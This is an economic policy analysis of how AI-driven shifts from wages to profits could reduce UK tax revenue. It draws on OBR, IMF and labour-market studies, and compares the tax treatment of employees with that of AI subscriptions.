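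The loss follows from the formula given earlier. The OBR puts the average effective rate at 46% on wages and 27% on profits:

20% of GDP × (46% − 27%) = 3.8% of GDP

Each percentage point of GDP that moves from wages to profits therefore costs the government about £6bn a year at the economy's current size. The £26bn loss used as an example in earlier sections would require a shift of just over four points.

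These losses are relative to the baseline, not to what the government collects today. The OBR expects real growth of around 1.5% a year, which would nearly double the economy in 45 years. Even with the lower wage share, real tax revenue would be about 75% higher in 2075-76 than in 2030-31, compared with about 95% higher in the baseline. Total wages would end the period roughly where they began in real terms, so the scenario is closer to 45 years of stagnation in total pay than to a sudden collapse.

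Losing 3.8% of GDP in tax revenue would worsen a long-term problem the government already has. In the baseline, spending other than debt interest rises from 40% of GDP to 49%, largely because of an ageing population and the growing cost of health care, while tax hardly rises. The lost revenue would make that nine-point gap about 40% larger.

### Why the tax rate on wages looks so high

A 46% rate is surprisingly high compared with the 31% for the £35,000 employee in the earlier example, whose job brings in £10,780 of tax. Income tax and employee and employer NICs together reach 46% of pay only at a salary of about £100,000.

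Some of the difference arises because high earners count for more in an average weighted by pay. But the OBR also seems to divide all income tax, including tax on pensions, rent, dividends and self-employment, by wages and salaries alone. Income tax and NICs together come to about 18.5% of GDP and wages to 40%, which gives a ratio of 46%.

Much of that other tax wouldn't disappear if wages fell. Excluding the £63bn of income tax that HMRC collects through self-assessment, the rate would be about 41%, and the loss in the scenario would be 2.8% of GDP, or £90bn. This correction is rough, since AI could also take work from self-employed translators and designers, but it suggests 3.8% is somewhat high for a shift of this size if the lost pay is spread evenly across the workforce.

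Wage losses may not be spread evenly. RAND expects AI to hit lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hardest. In the United States, the top 10% of earners receive about half of all pre-tax income and pay 76% of federal individual income tax.

British tax rates make the same point. Suppose AI replaces a solicitor on £100,000 at no cost, and the law firm keeps the whole saving as profit. The government loses about £45,700 in wage taxes and collects £28,600 more in corporation tax, so it is £17,100 worse off. If AI replaces the employee on £35,000 on the same terms, the government loses only £900. (In the earlier example it lost £4,655, because the firm paid £15,000 to an AI supplier and the calculation counted no tax from the supplier.)

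The Treasury should be much more concerned about losing solicitors' pay than about losing the same amount of call-centre pay, at least while the savings stay in Britain as profit. The OBR notes that a change in the distribution of earnings could alter effective tax rates, but it keeps them fixed in the scenario.

### How much growth would make up the loss

In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warn that governments assume in their AI plans that higher productivity will bring in more tax. The Treasury's written answer of July 2025 is a fair example of this.

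The OBR doesn't calculate how much extra growth would make up for the lower wage share, but its figures are enough to work it out. If tax falls from 38% to 34.2% of GDP, GDP would have to be about 11% larger than in the baseline to raise the same revenue in pounds (38 ÷ 34.2 ≈ 1.11).

The same method works for smaller shifts. The last two columns of the table show how long the economy would take to grow by the required amount if AI added 0.2 or 0.8 percentage points a year to growth.

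| Fall in wage share | Tax lost each year, at current GDP | Extra GDP needed | Years at 0.2 points | Years at 0.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | £30bn | 2.6% | 13 | 3 |
| 10 points | £60bn | 5.3% | 26 | 6 |
| 20 points | £121bn | 11.1% | 53 | 13 |

The two growth rates come from the OBR, whose central estimate is that AI could add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. Its alternatives range from less than 0.1 to 0.8 points. Over ten years, an extra 0.2 points a year would make the economy about 2% larger and 0.8 points about 8% larger, neither of which is enough to make up for a 20-point fall.

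But the wage share takes 45 years to fall in the scenario, so most of the revenue loss comes late. If it fell at a steady pace, it would be down 4.4 percentage points after ten years, and the economy would need to be about 2.3% larger to compensate. The central estimate of a 2% boost from AI would nearly cover that. A larger shortfall would develop later if AI's boost to growth faded and the wage share kept falling.

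All these figures assume that the government collects the same share of the extra GDP as it does of existing GDP. If all the extra output went to profits and the government taxed them at only 27%, the economy would have to be 14% larger to cover the 20-point fall.

In its October forecast, the OBR still expected AI to add 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the medium term. Its central forecast includes this growth, so the Treasury is already counting on the revenue. If AI adds exactly that much and also lowers the wage share, tax revenue will fall short of the forecast by the full amount lost to the lower wage share. Only a contribution above 0.2 points would help to fill the gap.

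The OBR has estimated that with a larger boost, in which productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than forecast for whatever reason, borrowing could be around £50bn lower by 2030-31. That would cover the revenue lost from a shift of about seven percentage points from wages to profits.

There is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. In September 2026, 30% of businesses said they used at least one type of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. Output per worker has grown faster since late 2024 than it did before the pandemic, both in information and communication (7.6% a year, up from 5.6%) and in professional, scientific and technical work (3.7%, up from 1.1%). But growth has also sped up in hotels and restaurants, where AI has probably changed much less, and the OBR warns that figures for single industries over short periods can be highly volatile.

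### Whether public spending would grow too

Revenue in pounds is the right target only if spending stays on its baseline path. The OBR generally assumes that spending grows in line with GDP, apart from the effects of ageing and similar pressures. If it does, the government would still be short by 3.8% of GDP, however large the economy became.

The usual reason to expect spending to keep up is "cost disease", which The Economist describes in its article in Hindustan Times. When AI makes software developers more productive, their wages rise. Hospitals and schools then have to pay more to keep their staff, even though nurses and teachers aren't producing more.

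But this argument depends on rising wages, which would also bring in more wage tax. If AI held wages down, public employers would be under less pressure to raise pay, and any benefits linked to earnings would grow more slowly. The government is therefore unlikely to face the highest costs and the lowest wage tax revenue at the same time.

### How far the wage share could fall

A 20-point fall would be a sharp break with the past. A broader measure of labour's share, which also includes items such as employers' pension contributions, has stayed around 55% of British GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread.

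The OBR uses a framework from Daron Acemoglu, one of Simon Johnson's co-authors on the 2023 memo, to explain how AI might change labour's share. The share could fall if AI replaces workers, and rise if AI creates new tasks that need a lot of labour. It could go either way if AI helps an accountant work faster, because the owners of the software may gain as well as the accountant.

The OBR estimates that over ten years AI could substitute for about 10% of the UK labour force and complement the work of another 30%. If that 10% earned average pay and all of that pay moved to profits, the wage share would fall by four percentage points and the government would lose about £24bn a year. This is a fifth of the loss in the long-run scenario, but probably still too high for a single decade because some of those people would keep their jobs or find others.

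The OBR places the 20-point fall at the upper end of the scenarios economists have explored, although Korinek and Lockwood consider a larger one. The main reason to take a 20-point fall seriously is that AI may differ from earlier technologies. In a 2024 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Lukasz Drozd and Marina Tavares suggest that earlier technologies automated tasks that were already heavily mechanised, whereas AI can automate tasks that were not.

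The official forecast already includes a modest shift towards profits. Over the next five years, the OBR expects corporate profits to grow by about 4.5% a year and labour income by just over 3%. It attributes this to firms rebuilding profit margins after absorbing higher energy costs and employer NICs, not to AI. It still expects total receipts to rise from 41.4% of GDP to 42.9%, partly because frozen thresholds bring more pay into tax. The Treasury therefore couldn't conclude from a falling wage share alone that AI was damaging its revenue.

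### If profits don't replace the lost wages

AB magazine's estimate, mentioned in the previous section, is that the government would lose £266bn if half of all workers lost their jobs. The OBR's scenario also halves the wage share, yet the loss is less than half as large. The difference is almost entirely tax on profits:

| Effect of halving the wage share | Share of GDP | At current GDP |
|---|---|---|
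| Wage taxes lost | 9.2% | £292bn |
| Extra tax on profits | 5.4% | £172bn |
| Net loss | 3.8% | £121bn |

The magazine's figure is close to the first row because it leaves out the second row. In the OBR's scenario, every pound that workers lose becomes profit, and existing British taxes collect 27p of it. If half of the extra profit were not taxed in Britain, the net loss would rise to 6.5% of GDP, or about £207bn.

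The OBR acknowledges that the gains could go offshore or to parts of the economy that are hard to tax, but its scenario doesn't allow for either. The scenario also appears to leave VAT receipts unchanged. That may be optimistic, because a shareholder who receives an extra £10,000 will probably spend less of it in British shops than the workers who used to earn it.

American modelling gives some idea of how weak the offset could be. RAND simulated a 10% fall in employment under four scenarios, which differed in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether a few AI companies can charge monopoly prices.

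| | Displaced workers find new jobs | They find no new work |
|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly prices for AI** | Business taxes rise by 0.8% of GDP, wage taxes hold up and total revenue rises | Business taxes rise by 0.2% of GDP and wage taxes fall by 1.5% |
| **Competitive prices for AI** | Wage taxes recover, but lower prices squeeze profits and the tax on them | Wage taxes fall, and lower prices squeeze profits too |

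In RAND's top right-hand case, business taxes replace only 13% of the lost wage taxes, compared with the 59% that taxes on profits replace in the OBR's scenario. RAND's figure is lower partly because it assumes that firms using AI compete, so they pass on savings to customers. If Britain recovered only 13%, halving the wage share would cost about £250bn a year, close to AB magazine's figure.

That comparison extrapolates well beyond RAND's result, which came from modelling a much smaller shock in a different tax system. If Britain's wage bill fell by 10%, the two offsets would give net revenue losses of £24bn and about £50bn. The loss depends more on how much of the lost wages becomes taxable British profit than on whether wages are taxed at 41% or 46%.

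The competitive cases carry another risk. If cheap AI lowers prices across the economy, tax receipts fall in cash terms but most government debt does not. British public debt is 96% of GDP. If prices fell by 5% and output stayed the same, debt would rise to about 101% of GDP, or slightly less because some government bonds are linked to inflation.

### The IMF's warning

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on their finances, also worries that profits may not fill the gap. It discusses this most fully in a staff note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a December 2025 IMF workshop. Around 50 IMF staff and outside experts considered what rapid advances in AI would do over five years, first if firms adopted it slowly and unevenly, then if they adopted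 it quickly and widely.

They expected lower employment and wage income to reduce income tax revenue in both cases, and more severely with fast adoption, even if the remaining workers earned more. Higher corporate taxes might only partly make up the loss, because capital can move, a few companies dominate the market and countries compete to offer low tax rates. Barhoumi and colleagues add that the problem is worst for countries that mainly consume AI services rather than produce them. This probably applies to Britain, which buys much of its AI from American companies.

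The note contains no estimate of how much revenue could be lost. It reports the judgement of well-informed people in a discussion exercise, with the standard disclaimer that their views are not necessarily those of the IMF. It is mainly useful for identifying which assumption in the OBR's scenario is most likely to be wrong for a country like Britain.

The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, told the Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok on 12 October 2026 that AI was a "slow-moving tsunami" that could strain public finances by shifting the economy away from labour (The Irish Times, *IMF chief alarmed at ‘slow-moving tsunami’ of AI for jobs, taxes*, 2026). Three days later, she wrote in an IMF blog that AI could "erode the tax base" (The Rio Times, *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age*, 2026).

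The blog also says AI might add about half a percentage point a year to growth over the next decade. That would make an economy about 5% larger, and at British tax rates the extra revenue would almost cover the loss from a ten-point fall in the wage share. The OBR's central estimate of the boost to British growth is less than half that.

Georgieva wants tax systems that neither favour automation too much nor hold it back, but she did not propose an AI tax. Barhoumi and colleagues advise governments to avoid "blunt 'robot taxes'" and to strengthen taxes on individuals' capital income. The second recommendation is closest to the last option the Telegraph reported.

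### The cost of supporting people without work

The OBR's scenario covers only tax. If wage taxes fell because people lost their jobs, the government would also have to pay for benefits and retraining.

Replacing the earnings of workers displaced by AI could cost a government more than the tax it loses. The Economist's article in Hindustan Times estimates that if AI reduced labour's share of national income by ten percentage points, Italy, the hardest-hit large country in the calculation, would lose about $90bn a year in tax. Its government would need another $200bn to replace all the displaced workers' earnings. Few governments would replace lost earnings in full, and British unemployment benefits fall far short of that, so the $200bn is an upper limit.

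Even without that extra spending, Italy's budget deficit could more than double as a share of GDP. France and Germany do almost as badly. The United States is affected less, and Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, do fairly well.

A ten-point fall would cost Britain about 1.9% of GDP at the OBR's tax rates. The government expects to borrow 4.2% of GDP this year, so the deficit would rise by a little less than half. The OBR forecasts borrowing of only 1.8% of GDP by 2030-31, when the same loss would double the deficit. This measure of labour income differs slightly from The Economist's, but Britain looks more exposed than Australia and, at least on this year's deficit, less exposed than Italy.

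For a smaller, more familiar shock, the OBR has estimated that if unemployment peaked at around 7%, borrowing would average £20bn a year more than in its central forecast. It currently forecasts a peak just above 5%. A rise in unemployment of about two percentage points could therefore cost nearly as much as a four-point fall in the wage share in which no one who lost a job received benefits.

AI could also raise the cost of government debt. The OBR mentions that other countries could come to dominate AI infrastructure and attract investment away from Britain, which would push up interest rates. Barhoumi and colleagues note that rates could rise before any extra growth appears, if investors expect AI to make the economy boom. A one-point rise would add about £16bn a year to British borrowing in the medium term, according to the OBR, or as much as a shift of two to three points from wages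 to profits.

AI might also make public services cheaper to run, which would help offset the lost tax. The OBR expects health spending to rise from 8% of GDP to 13% by 2075-76. It would reach only about 9% if better technology or tighter budgets removed the cost pressures that come on top of ageing. That saving of around 4% of GDP is slightly larger than the whole loss of tax in the AI scenario, but AI would have to make hospitals much more productive to achieve it.

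### What tax thresholds would do

The OBR also assumes that governments will leave the tax system broadly unchanged for 45 years, which is unlikely. So its scenario shows the pressure a future Chancellor would have to respond to.

Existing law might seem to replace the lost revenue without any new policy. The baseline assumes that tax thresholds rise with earnings after 2030-31, but the legal default is for most of them to rise with prices. Since earnings normally grow faster than prices, the default would work like a milder version of the current freeze. The OBR calculates that it would raise income tax revenue from 12% of GDP to 18% by 2075-76, which is more than enough to replace the 3.8% of GDP lost in the AI scenario.

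The calculation requires earnings to grow 1.7 percentage points a year faster than prices. In the AI scenario, the total wage bill barely grows in real terms, so average earnings could grow that fast only if the number of people in work fell by about half. If most people kept their jobs and their pay stagnated, thresholds linked to prices would bring in little extra money. The government would have to raise tax rates or find something else to tax.

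## Whether AI is reducing jobs and pay in Britain

British employers have cut hiring most sharply in the occupations where AI could do more of the work. AI probably explains some of this. But vacancies in those jobs were already falling before ChatGPT came out, and researchers have not yet separated AI's effect from the effects of interest rates, payroll taxes and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

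There are three kinds of evidence on whether AI is reducing jobs and pay in Britain. Exposure estimates show which tasks AI could perform, and so where losses might occur. Adoption surveys record whether and how firms use AI. Outcome studies track hiring, employment and pay, and are the best guide to whether people have lost work.

### What AI could do

In November 2025, the OBR estimated that AI could substitute for about 10% of the labour force and complement another 30%. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published in January, cites a much higher IMF estimate that about 70% of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60% in the United States.

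The IMF splits those workers almost evenly into two groups. About 35% of the workforce are in jobs where people may not accept unsupervised AI, for example because mistakes would be serious. Another 32% are in jobs where AI is more likely to do the work itself. The second figure is about three times the OBR's 10%, probably in large part because the IMF counts everyone in such an occupation, while the OBR estimated how much work AI would take over within ten years. The government's assessment treats exposure figures as indicative because researchers have done little to check them against what later happened to jobs.

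AI has improved considerably since the OBR made its estimate. In an October 2025 test cited in the assessment, the best model matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half of a set of tasks that took them seven hours on average. By June 2026, *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* (Powell, 2026) put the success rate at 71% for tasks that take a person a full working day. Real work often involves vaguer instructions and more revision than the October test did, so that test somewhat overstates what AI can do, as does the 71% figure if its tasks were equally self-contained. Even so, the OBR's 10% now looks more likely to understate than overstate what AI could do, though it may still be a reasonable guide to how many people AI displaces.

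### What firms use

In June 2026, 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI, up from 12% in September 2023, according to the ONS, Britain's statistics office. The share was 58% in information and communication and 13% in construction. But only 10% of the businesses using AI said they used it extensively, which is about 3.5% of all businesses of that size, and only 15% said that more than half of their employees worked with it daily.

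A separate government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), had similar results. It involved 3,503 telephone interviews between January and April. According to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026), the survey found that 32% of businesses used AI, double the share a year earlier, but only 14% considered it highly or critically important to their operations.

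Other surveys produce much higher numbers. In one the ONS cites, senior executives at 71% of British firms reported using AI. The ONS finds that 55% of workers use it for work or education. Some of them are presumably using chatbots their employers don't know about, so the 35% figure may understate how much work AI already does.

Few employers say AI has changed the size of their workforce. Among businesses using it to improve their operations, 63% told the ONS that headcount had not changed, 6% said it had fallen and 1% said it had risen. The rest were unsure or said the question did not apply. These answers could miss some of the effect, since a manager who decides not to advertise a graduate job may not count that as a cut.

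A Morgan Stanley survey found far larger losses, a net 8% of jobs over 12 months, according to The Independent's *AI job cuts hitting UK hardest, research finds*. That can't be true of the whole economy, because 8% of Britain's roughly 30 million employees would be about 2.4 million jobs. Sharma's *AI is boosting UK productivity, but it's coming at a cost* reports that payroll records show a fall of only 133,000 between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026. The bank presumably surveyed firms that were unusually affected by AI.

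In a Deloitte survey, 52% of finance chiefs at large companies expected AI to reduce headcount, according to The Straits Times' *AI to cut headcount at more than half of British firms*. Deloitte surveyed only 66 people, and they were describing plans rather than cuts they had already made. But 67% said they had made just a quarter of the changes they eventually expected from AI, so small effects today are a poor guide to the next few years.

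### What happened to hiring and employment

Several British studies examine what happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Generative AI* (Egan, 2026) and *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026) compare job adverts in occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. Bank of England staff wrote both for a blog that does not represent the Bank's official view. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) presents an exposure index for British jobs and estimates how many adverts employers would have posted if earlier hiring patterns had continued.

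Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, studied employment as well as job adverts, as the university reported in *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). Bloomberg Economics was more sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026).

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
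| Egan | Online job adverts since mid-2022 | Most and least exposed fifths of occupations | Adverts fell almost 40% in the most exposed fifth, more than twice the fall in the least exposed |
| Schlicht | Online job adverts in 26 occupational groups, 2023 to early 2026 | High, middle and low exposure | Falls of 15%, 10% and 6% |
| Henseke and colleagues | Job adverts up to the second quarter of 2025 | What earlier hiring patterns would have produced | 5.5% fewer adverts |
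| King's College London | Millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles, 2021 to 2025 | More and less exposed firms, before and after ChatGPT | Employment 4.5% lower and junior employment 5.8% lower at highly exposed firms |
| Bloomberg Economics | Vacancies in exposed roles | Before and after ChatGPT | Already falling before ChatGPT, and rising since summer 2024 |

The two Bank of England results are closer than they look, because Schlicht's percentages seem to be average changes per year, which is how Sharma reads them. Over three years, falls of 15% a year would reduce adverts by 39%, and falls of 6% a year would reduce them by 17%. These totals are close to Egan's figures. Both economists used ONS data on online adverts, however, so the second result is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

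The King's study is more useful for estimating lost tax because people pay tax on jobs, not adverts. Klein Teeselink scored each firm's exposure to AI based on its staff's occupations. In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), he explained that more and less exposed firms had followed similar paths before ChatGPT and then gradually diverged. The 4.5% is the resulting gap between them. If less exposed firms hired some of the people that more exposed firms didn't, total employment fell by less than 4.5%.

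Advertised salaries in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by £2,951, or 6.3%, and the number of adverts fell by 23.4%. Average pay in highly exposed firms rose by more than £1,300, but that was because they had fewer junior staff, so it doesn't mean that individual employees got a rise.

The AI Economics Institute does not appear to have published an outcome study of its own yet.

### Whether the fall has lasted

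The studies disagree about whether hiring in exposed jobs has recovered. The government's assessment cites a December 2025 version of the King's paper in which the fall in job adverts became clear about seven months after ChatGPT's release, grew for a while, and had disappeared after around 20 months. That would be July 2024, almost exactly when Bloomberg Economics finds vacancies starting to rise. But Henseke and colleagues still found a shortfall in mid-2025.

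The studies may disagree partly because they compare different things. Job adverts can rise from a low point, as Bloomberg Economics found, and still be below the number expected from earlier hiring patterns. Schlicht's averages cover more than three years, so they could hide a recovery halfway through.

The timing also makes it unlikely that AI directly replaced many workers at first. Hiring had weakened by mid-2023, but only 12% of businesses with ten or more staff used any AI that September. Klein Teeselink told Singh that his results could "all just reflect uncertainty", with firms hiring less because they did not know whether they would need the staff in a few years. If so, hiring could partly recover once firms are more certain, or the losses could become permanent if firms decide they can manage without the extra staff.

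Evidence from abroad is just as mixed. American payroll data show a 13% relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, according to Egan. A Danish study described in the government's assessment found that AI adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. It has the advantage of measuring actual use, but it dates from 2025 and offers little evidence about the AI agents that firms have started using since.

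### Other explanations for weak hiring

Higher interest rates may account for much of the early fall. The Bank of England began raising rates in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release, and first cut them in August 2024. In the Bloomberg analysis, vacancies in exposed jobs fell and recovered on a similar timetable, while AI use kept growing. According to the government's assessment, the Yale Budget Lab makes the same argument about the United States, saying that higher rates hit information, finance and professional services especially hard and that these sectors also have many jobs exposed to AI.

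Many firms had also hired too many people after the pandemic, and Schlicht lists the correction of that over-hiring among the reasons total UK vacancies nearly halved from their 2022 peak. Remote work is another possible cause, because it makes junior staff more expensive to train. Finance, technology and professional services moved to remote work more than most sectors, so a study comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs could easily mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI.

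**Employer NICs** are a better explanation for recent losses in low-paid work. In April 2025, the rate rose from 13.8% to 15% and the threshold fell from £9,100 to £5,000. This added about 2.4% to the cost of employing someone on £35,000, but 5.2% for a part-time worker on £12,000. Hospitality, where AI can do relatively little of the work, accounted for 53% of the jobs lost between October 2024 and August 2025. But the tax rise can't explain why firms were advertising fewer professional jobs in 2023, long before the government announced it.

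**The minimum wage** also matters most for low-paid jobs. Boboc (2026), in *Five lessons from the OBR forecasts*, blames the Employment Rights Act 2025 and repeated minimum wage increases for a weak labour market, with youth unemployment at its highest since 2011. He doesn't estimate how much each contributed. In the King's study, employment fell by 9.6% at high-paying exposed firms and hardly changed at low-paying ones, whereas a higher minimum wage would usually affect low-paying firms more. But some of the steepest falls in Schlicht's data were in customer service (23%) and administration (22%), where pay is often modest, so the minimum wage could have contributed there.

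**Weak growth** is a less convincing explanation for low hiring in the sectors most exposed to AI, at least in 2026. The CBI (2026) says that professional services and the information and communications sector have supported much of the economy's resilience this year, partly because of AI. If firms in a growing sector are still reluctant to hire, a lack of customers is probably not the main reason.

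Economists at the London School of Economics estimate that productivity grew by 1.6% a year between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with 0.3% over the previous decade. Sharma reports that they think AI is probably behind this. But their estimate relies partly on payroll records, which show 133,000 fewer people in work. Official statistics show 377,000 more over the same period, which would make productivity growth look slower.

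These causes can also reinforce each other, because a firm facing higher employment costs has more reason to try AI. Ministers received a parliamentary question about this in May 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and Automation*, Dearden (2026) replied that there was "limited conclusive evidence AI is reducing employment", but did not assess the effect of higher employment costs.

AI's most likely effect so far is therefore on junior hiring in professional jobs. The estimates of around 5% from King's and from Henseke and colleagues are probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, because they can include the effects of anything else that hit exposed jobs harder than others after 2022.

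### Whether the losses fall on high earners or entrants

Roughly 60% of income tax comes from the top tenth of taxpayers. The £100,000 solicitor in the earlier example earns four times as much as an entrant on £25,000 but generates seven times as much in wage taxes.

In the King's results, employment fell most at high-paying firms, which is bad news for the Treasury, but the fall was mainly among junior staff, whose wages yield less tax. Suppose a firm has 60 juniors on £30,000 and 40 senior staff on £70,000. If it employs five fewer juniors, its headcount falls by 5%, but the taxes on its wages fall by only 2.6%.

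The lost tax could grow over time. A junior on £30,000 generates about £8,600 a year in wage taxes, and about £28,600 if they are later promoted to a £70,000 job. Klein Teeselink worries that firms without junior staff will have nobody to promote. If those firms then paid more to attract the few experienced people available, the government would recover some of the tax. But many of those who never got a first job could spend their careers in lower-paid work.

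Lower pay would reduce revenue even if nobody lost a job. Advertised salaries fell by £2,951, which implies they started at about £46,800. Each person hired at the lower salary generates about £1,270 less in wage taxes a year. If the employer keeps the savings as profit, the government recovers about £850 in corporation tax and loses about £420 overall.

AI won't necessarily lower pay in jobs exposed to it. Klein Teeselink and Dan Carey have early evidence that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. When AI does the easy parts of a job, fewer people are qualified for what remains, and salaries tend to rise relative to those in jobs where AI does the hard parts. An accountant who no longer has to enter invoices might therefore earn more and pay more tax, while one whose software gives the difficult advice might face competition from people with much less training.

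### Whether tax receipts show a shortfall

The tax figures show no clear sign of losses from AI so far. Ross Martin (2026) reports that in March 2026 the OBR cut its forecast of 2025-26 revenue from NICs and from income tax outside self-assessment by £1.5bn because of weak labour market data. The cut is about 0.3% of what these taxes raise, and the OBR did not attribute it to AI. In October, the OBR still expected income tax and NICs to be the largest cause of a rising tax burden, according to LBC's *Budget 2026 forecasts* (2026).

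A small loss would be easy to miss, though, because frozen tax thresholds are pushing revenue up at the same time. If highly exposed firms and their staff pay a third of the £516bn expected from NICs and from income tax outside self-assessment, and AI has reduced that third by 2.6%, as in the example above, the government would be losing about £4.5bn a year. The OBR's average forecasting error for total receipts equals about £57bn this year, so nobody could identify a £4.5bn loss from the national total.

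Tax receipts from the exposed sectors would be better evidence. Financial and related professional services generated £110.2bn of tax in 2024, or 12.3% of all receipts, according to City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill*. That shows how much revenue is at stake, but one year's figure can't show whether it is falling. Bloomberg Economics found that the number of private-sector workers had risen in several vulnerable sectors since ChatGPT's release, which makes a large shortfall there less likely.

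Even sector figures can obscure changes in particular jobs. When Schlicht compared occupations, those more exposed to AI had much weaker job advertising, with a correlation of −0.70. Across whole industries the correlation was only +0.08, because an industry such as professional services includes both accountants and building staff. A sector could therefore lose many junior analysts while its total employment held up. The Treasury would lose no revenue if the sector also hired enough well-paid people to replace the tax those analysts would have paid.

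### Why forecasters disagree about speed

Forecasts differ so much because AI has to pass through several stages before it affects employment, and each can take months or decades. Powell's think tank, IPPR, has scenarios ranging from no job losses to eight million. She points out that firms may not adopt a capable model, and those that do may not replace workers. A law firm might have software that can draft a contract but wait to use it until it knows who is liable for mistakes. Its clients might still want to talk to a solicitor, or the software might cost more than a trainee.

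Two scenarios published for the British Chambers of Commerce in November 2026 illustrate how much adoption matters. In the moderate scenario, AI raises productivity by 35% across 4% of work tasks by 2030, and GDP is around 2% higher by the end of 2031 than it would otherwise have been. In the higher scenario, AI raises productivity by 57% across 12% of tasks, and GDP is more than 10% higher. The gain per task is about 1.6 times as large in the higher scenario, but AI affects three times as many tasks, so most of the difference in GDP comes from how widely firms use AI. That is harder to predict from tests of what models can do.

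Demand is the other large uncertainty. If AI halves the price of a piece of research and customers buy three times as much, the industry may need more researchers even though each project takes half the time. It will need fewer if customers buy only a little more. Klein Teeselink says economists know little about which jobs would grow in this way and which would shrink, so forecasters who agree on how fast AI will improve can still disagree about whether employment will rise or fall.

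## Whether an AI tax would correct a bias against hiring

The UK taxes a firm's spending on employees more heavily than its spending on AI software. For most employers, the gap is wider than popular accounts suggest. But it changes a firm's decision only when the software costs nearly as much as the employee. An AI tax is probably not the best way to close the gap.

### The same money spent on a person and on software

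A firm that employs someone on £35,000 spends £39,500 in total. Suppose it could spend the same amount on an AI subscription instead. The table shows where the money would go in each case, for an ordinary VAT-registered firm and for an insurer that can't reclaim any VAT. The payroll figures are based on the government's *Rates and thresholds for employers 2026 to 2027*.

| | Employee | AI subscription, ordinary firm | AI subscription, insurer |
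|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £39,500 | £39,500 | £39,500 |
| Employer NICs | £4,500 | £0 | £0 |
| Income tax and employee NICs | £6,280 | £0 | £0 |
| VAT the firm can't reclaim | £0 | £0 | £6,583 |
| Amount that reaches the worker or supplier | £28,720 | £39,500 | £32,917 |
| Tax as a share of total cost | 27% | 0% | 17% |
| Corporation tax saved by deducting the cost | £9,875 | £9,875 | £9,875 |

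The last row is the same in every column because all three costs are deductible, so corporation tax gives neither the employee nor the software an advantage.

Progress, which compares a worker's taxes with the VAT on an AI agent, puts the average wedge at 31.4%. But an ordinary firm reclaims the £7,900 of VAT on a £39,500 subscription. If the supplier is abroad, the firm charges itself the VAT and reclaims it on the same return. The real comparison for this employee is 27% against nothing, so Progress understates its own case. (At this year's rates, a wedge of 31.4% corresponds to a salary of about £53,000.)

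For the insurer, VAT adds 20% to the price of software, while employer NICs add only 13% to the employee's salary. The total tax wedge is still larger on the employee, but the gap is much smaller than for a firm that sells accounting services, for example. Banks and insurers can often reclaim part of their VAT, which puts them between the last two columns. Finance is one of the sectors most exposed to AI, so the claim that tax favours software is weakest where it might matter a lot.

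The wedge also varies between employees. Employers pay no NICs on the first £50,270 earned by someone under 21, or by an apprentice under 25, which reduces the wedge on a £35,000 salary to 18%. Eligible employers can also take up to £10,500 a year off their total NICs bill, which covers the NICs on two £35,000 salaries with £1,500 left over. A small firm deciding whether to hire a second employee or buy an AI subscription may therefore pay no employer NICs, but the allowance doesn't reduce the NICs a large firm pays when it hires its thousandth employee.

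### Equipment and full expensing

Full expensing gives a company the same corporation tax saving for buying machines as for paying wages, though critics of automation often describe it as a subsidy for machines. A company that spends £100,000 on either a server or wages saves £25,000 in corporation tax that year.

If the company could use only this year's ordinary allowance of 14%, it would have to spread the deductions over many years. At an interest rate of 5%, they would be worth about three-quarters as much as an immediate deduction. The tax system would then favour spending on wages over spending on servers, a bias that full expensing removes.

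The real subsidy arises when the company borrows to buy the machine. If it borrows the £100,000 at 6%, it can deduct £6,000 of interest a year, which saves another £1,500 a year in tax on a machine whose cost it has already written off. Bret Bogenschneider, the Texas accounting professor, has suggested removing or phasing out the interest deduction when companies borrow to invest in AI or robots, according to Transformer. The Treasury could avoid having to define AI by doing this for all equipment that qualifies for full expensing.

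None of this applies directly to a firm that rents AI by the month, which deducts the fee. Its supplier may use full expensing for a British data centre, and competition may force the supplier to pass on some of the benefit.

### The supplier's own taxes

The government still collects some tax from the £39,500 that an ordinary firm pays for AI, because the supplier has staff and profits. Suppose a British supplier spends £10,000 of it on engineers who earn £80,000 each, makes £8,000 of profit and spends the rest on chips, electricity and other costs. The tax wedge on an £80,000 salary is 38%, so the government collects about £3,760 from the engineers' pay and £2,000 in corporation tax, which is about 15% of the subscription in total.

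The American essay *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* argues that it is misleading to treat a robot as pure capital, because it also contains the labour of the people who designed it, who often pay higher tax rates than the workers it could replace. This is a good point about incentives, since the supplier will try to recover its taxes through its prices. It is less reassuring about the Treasury's revenue, because if the engineers work in California, their taxes may raise the price of a subscription in Leeds but go to other governments.

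### When the tax difference changes a decision

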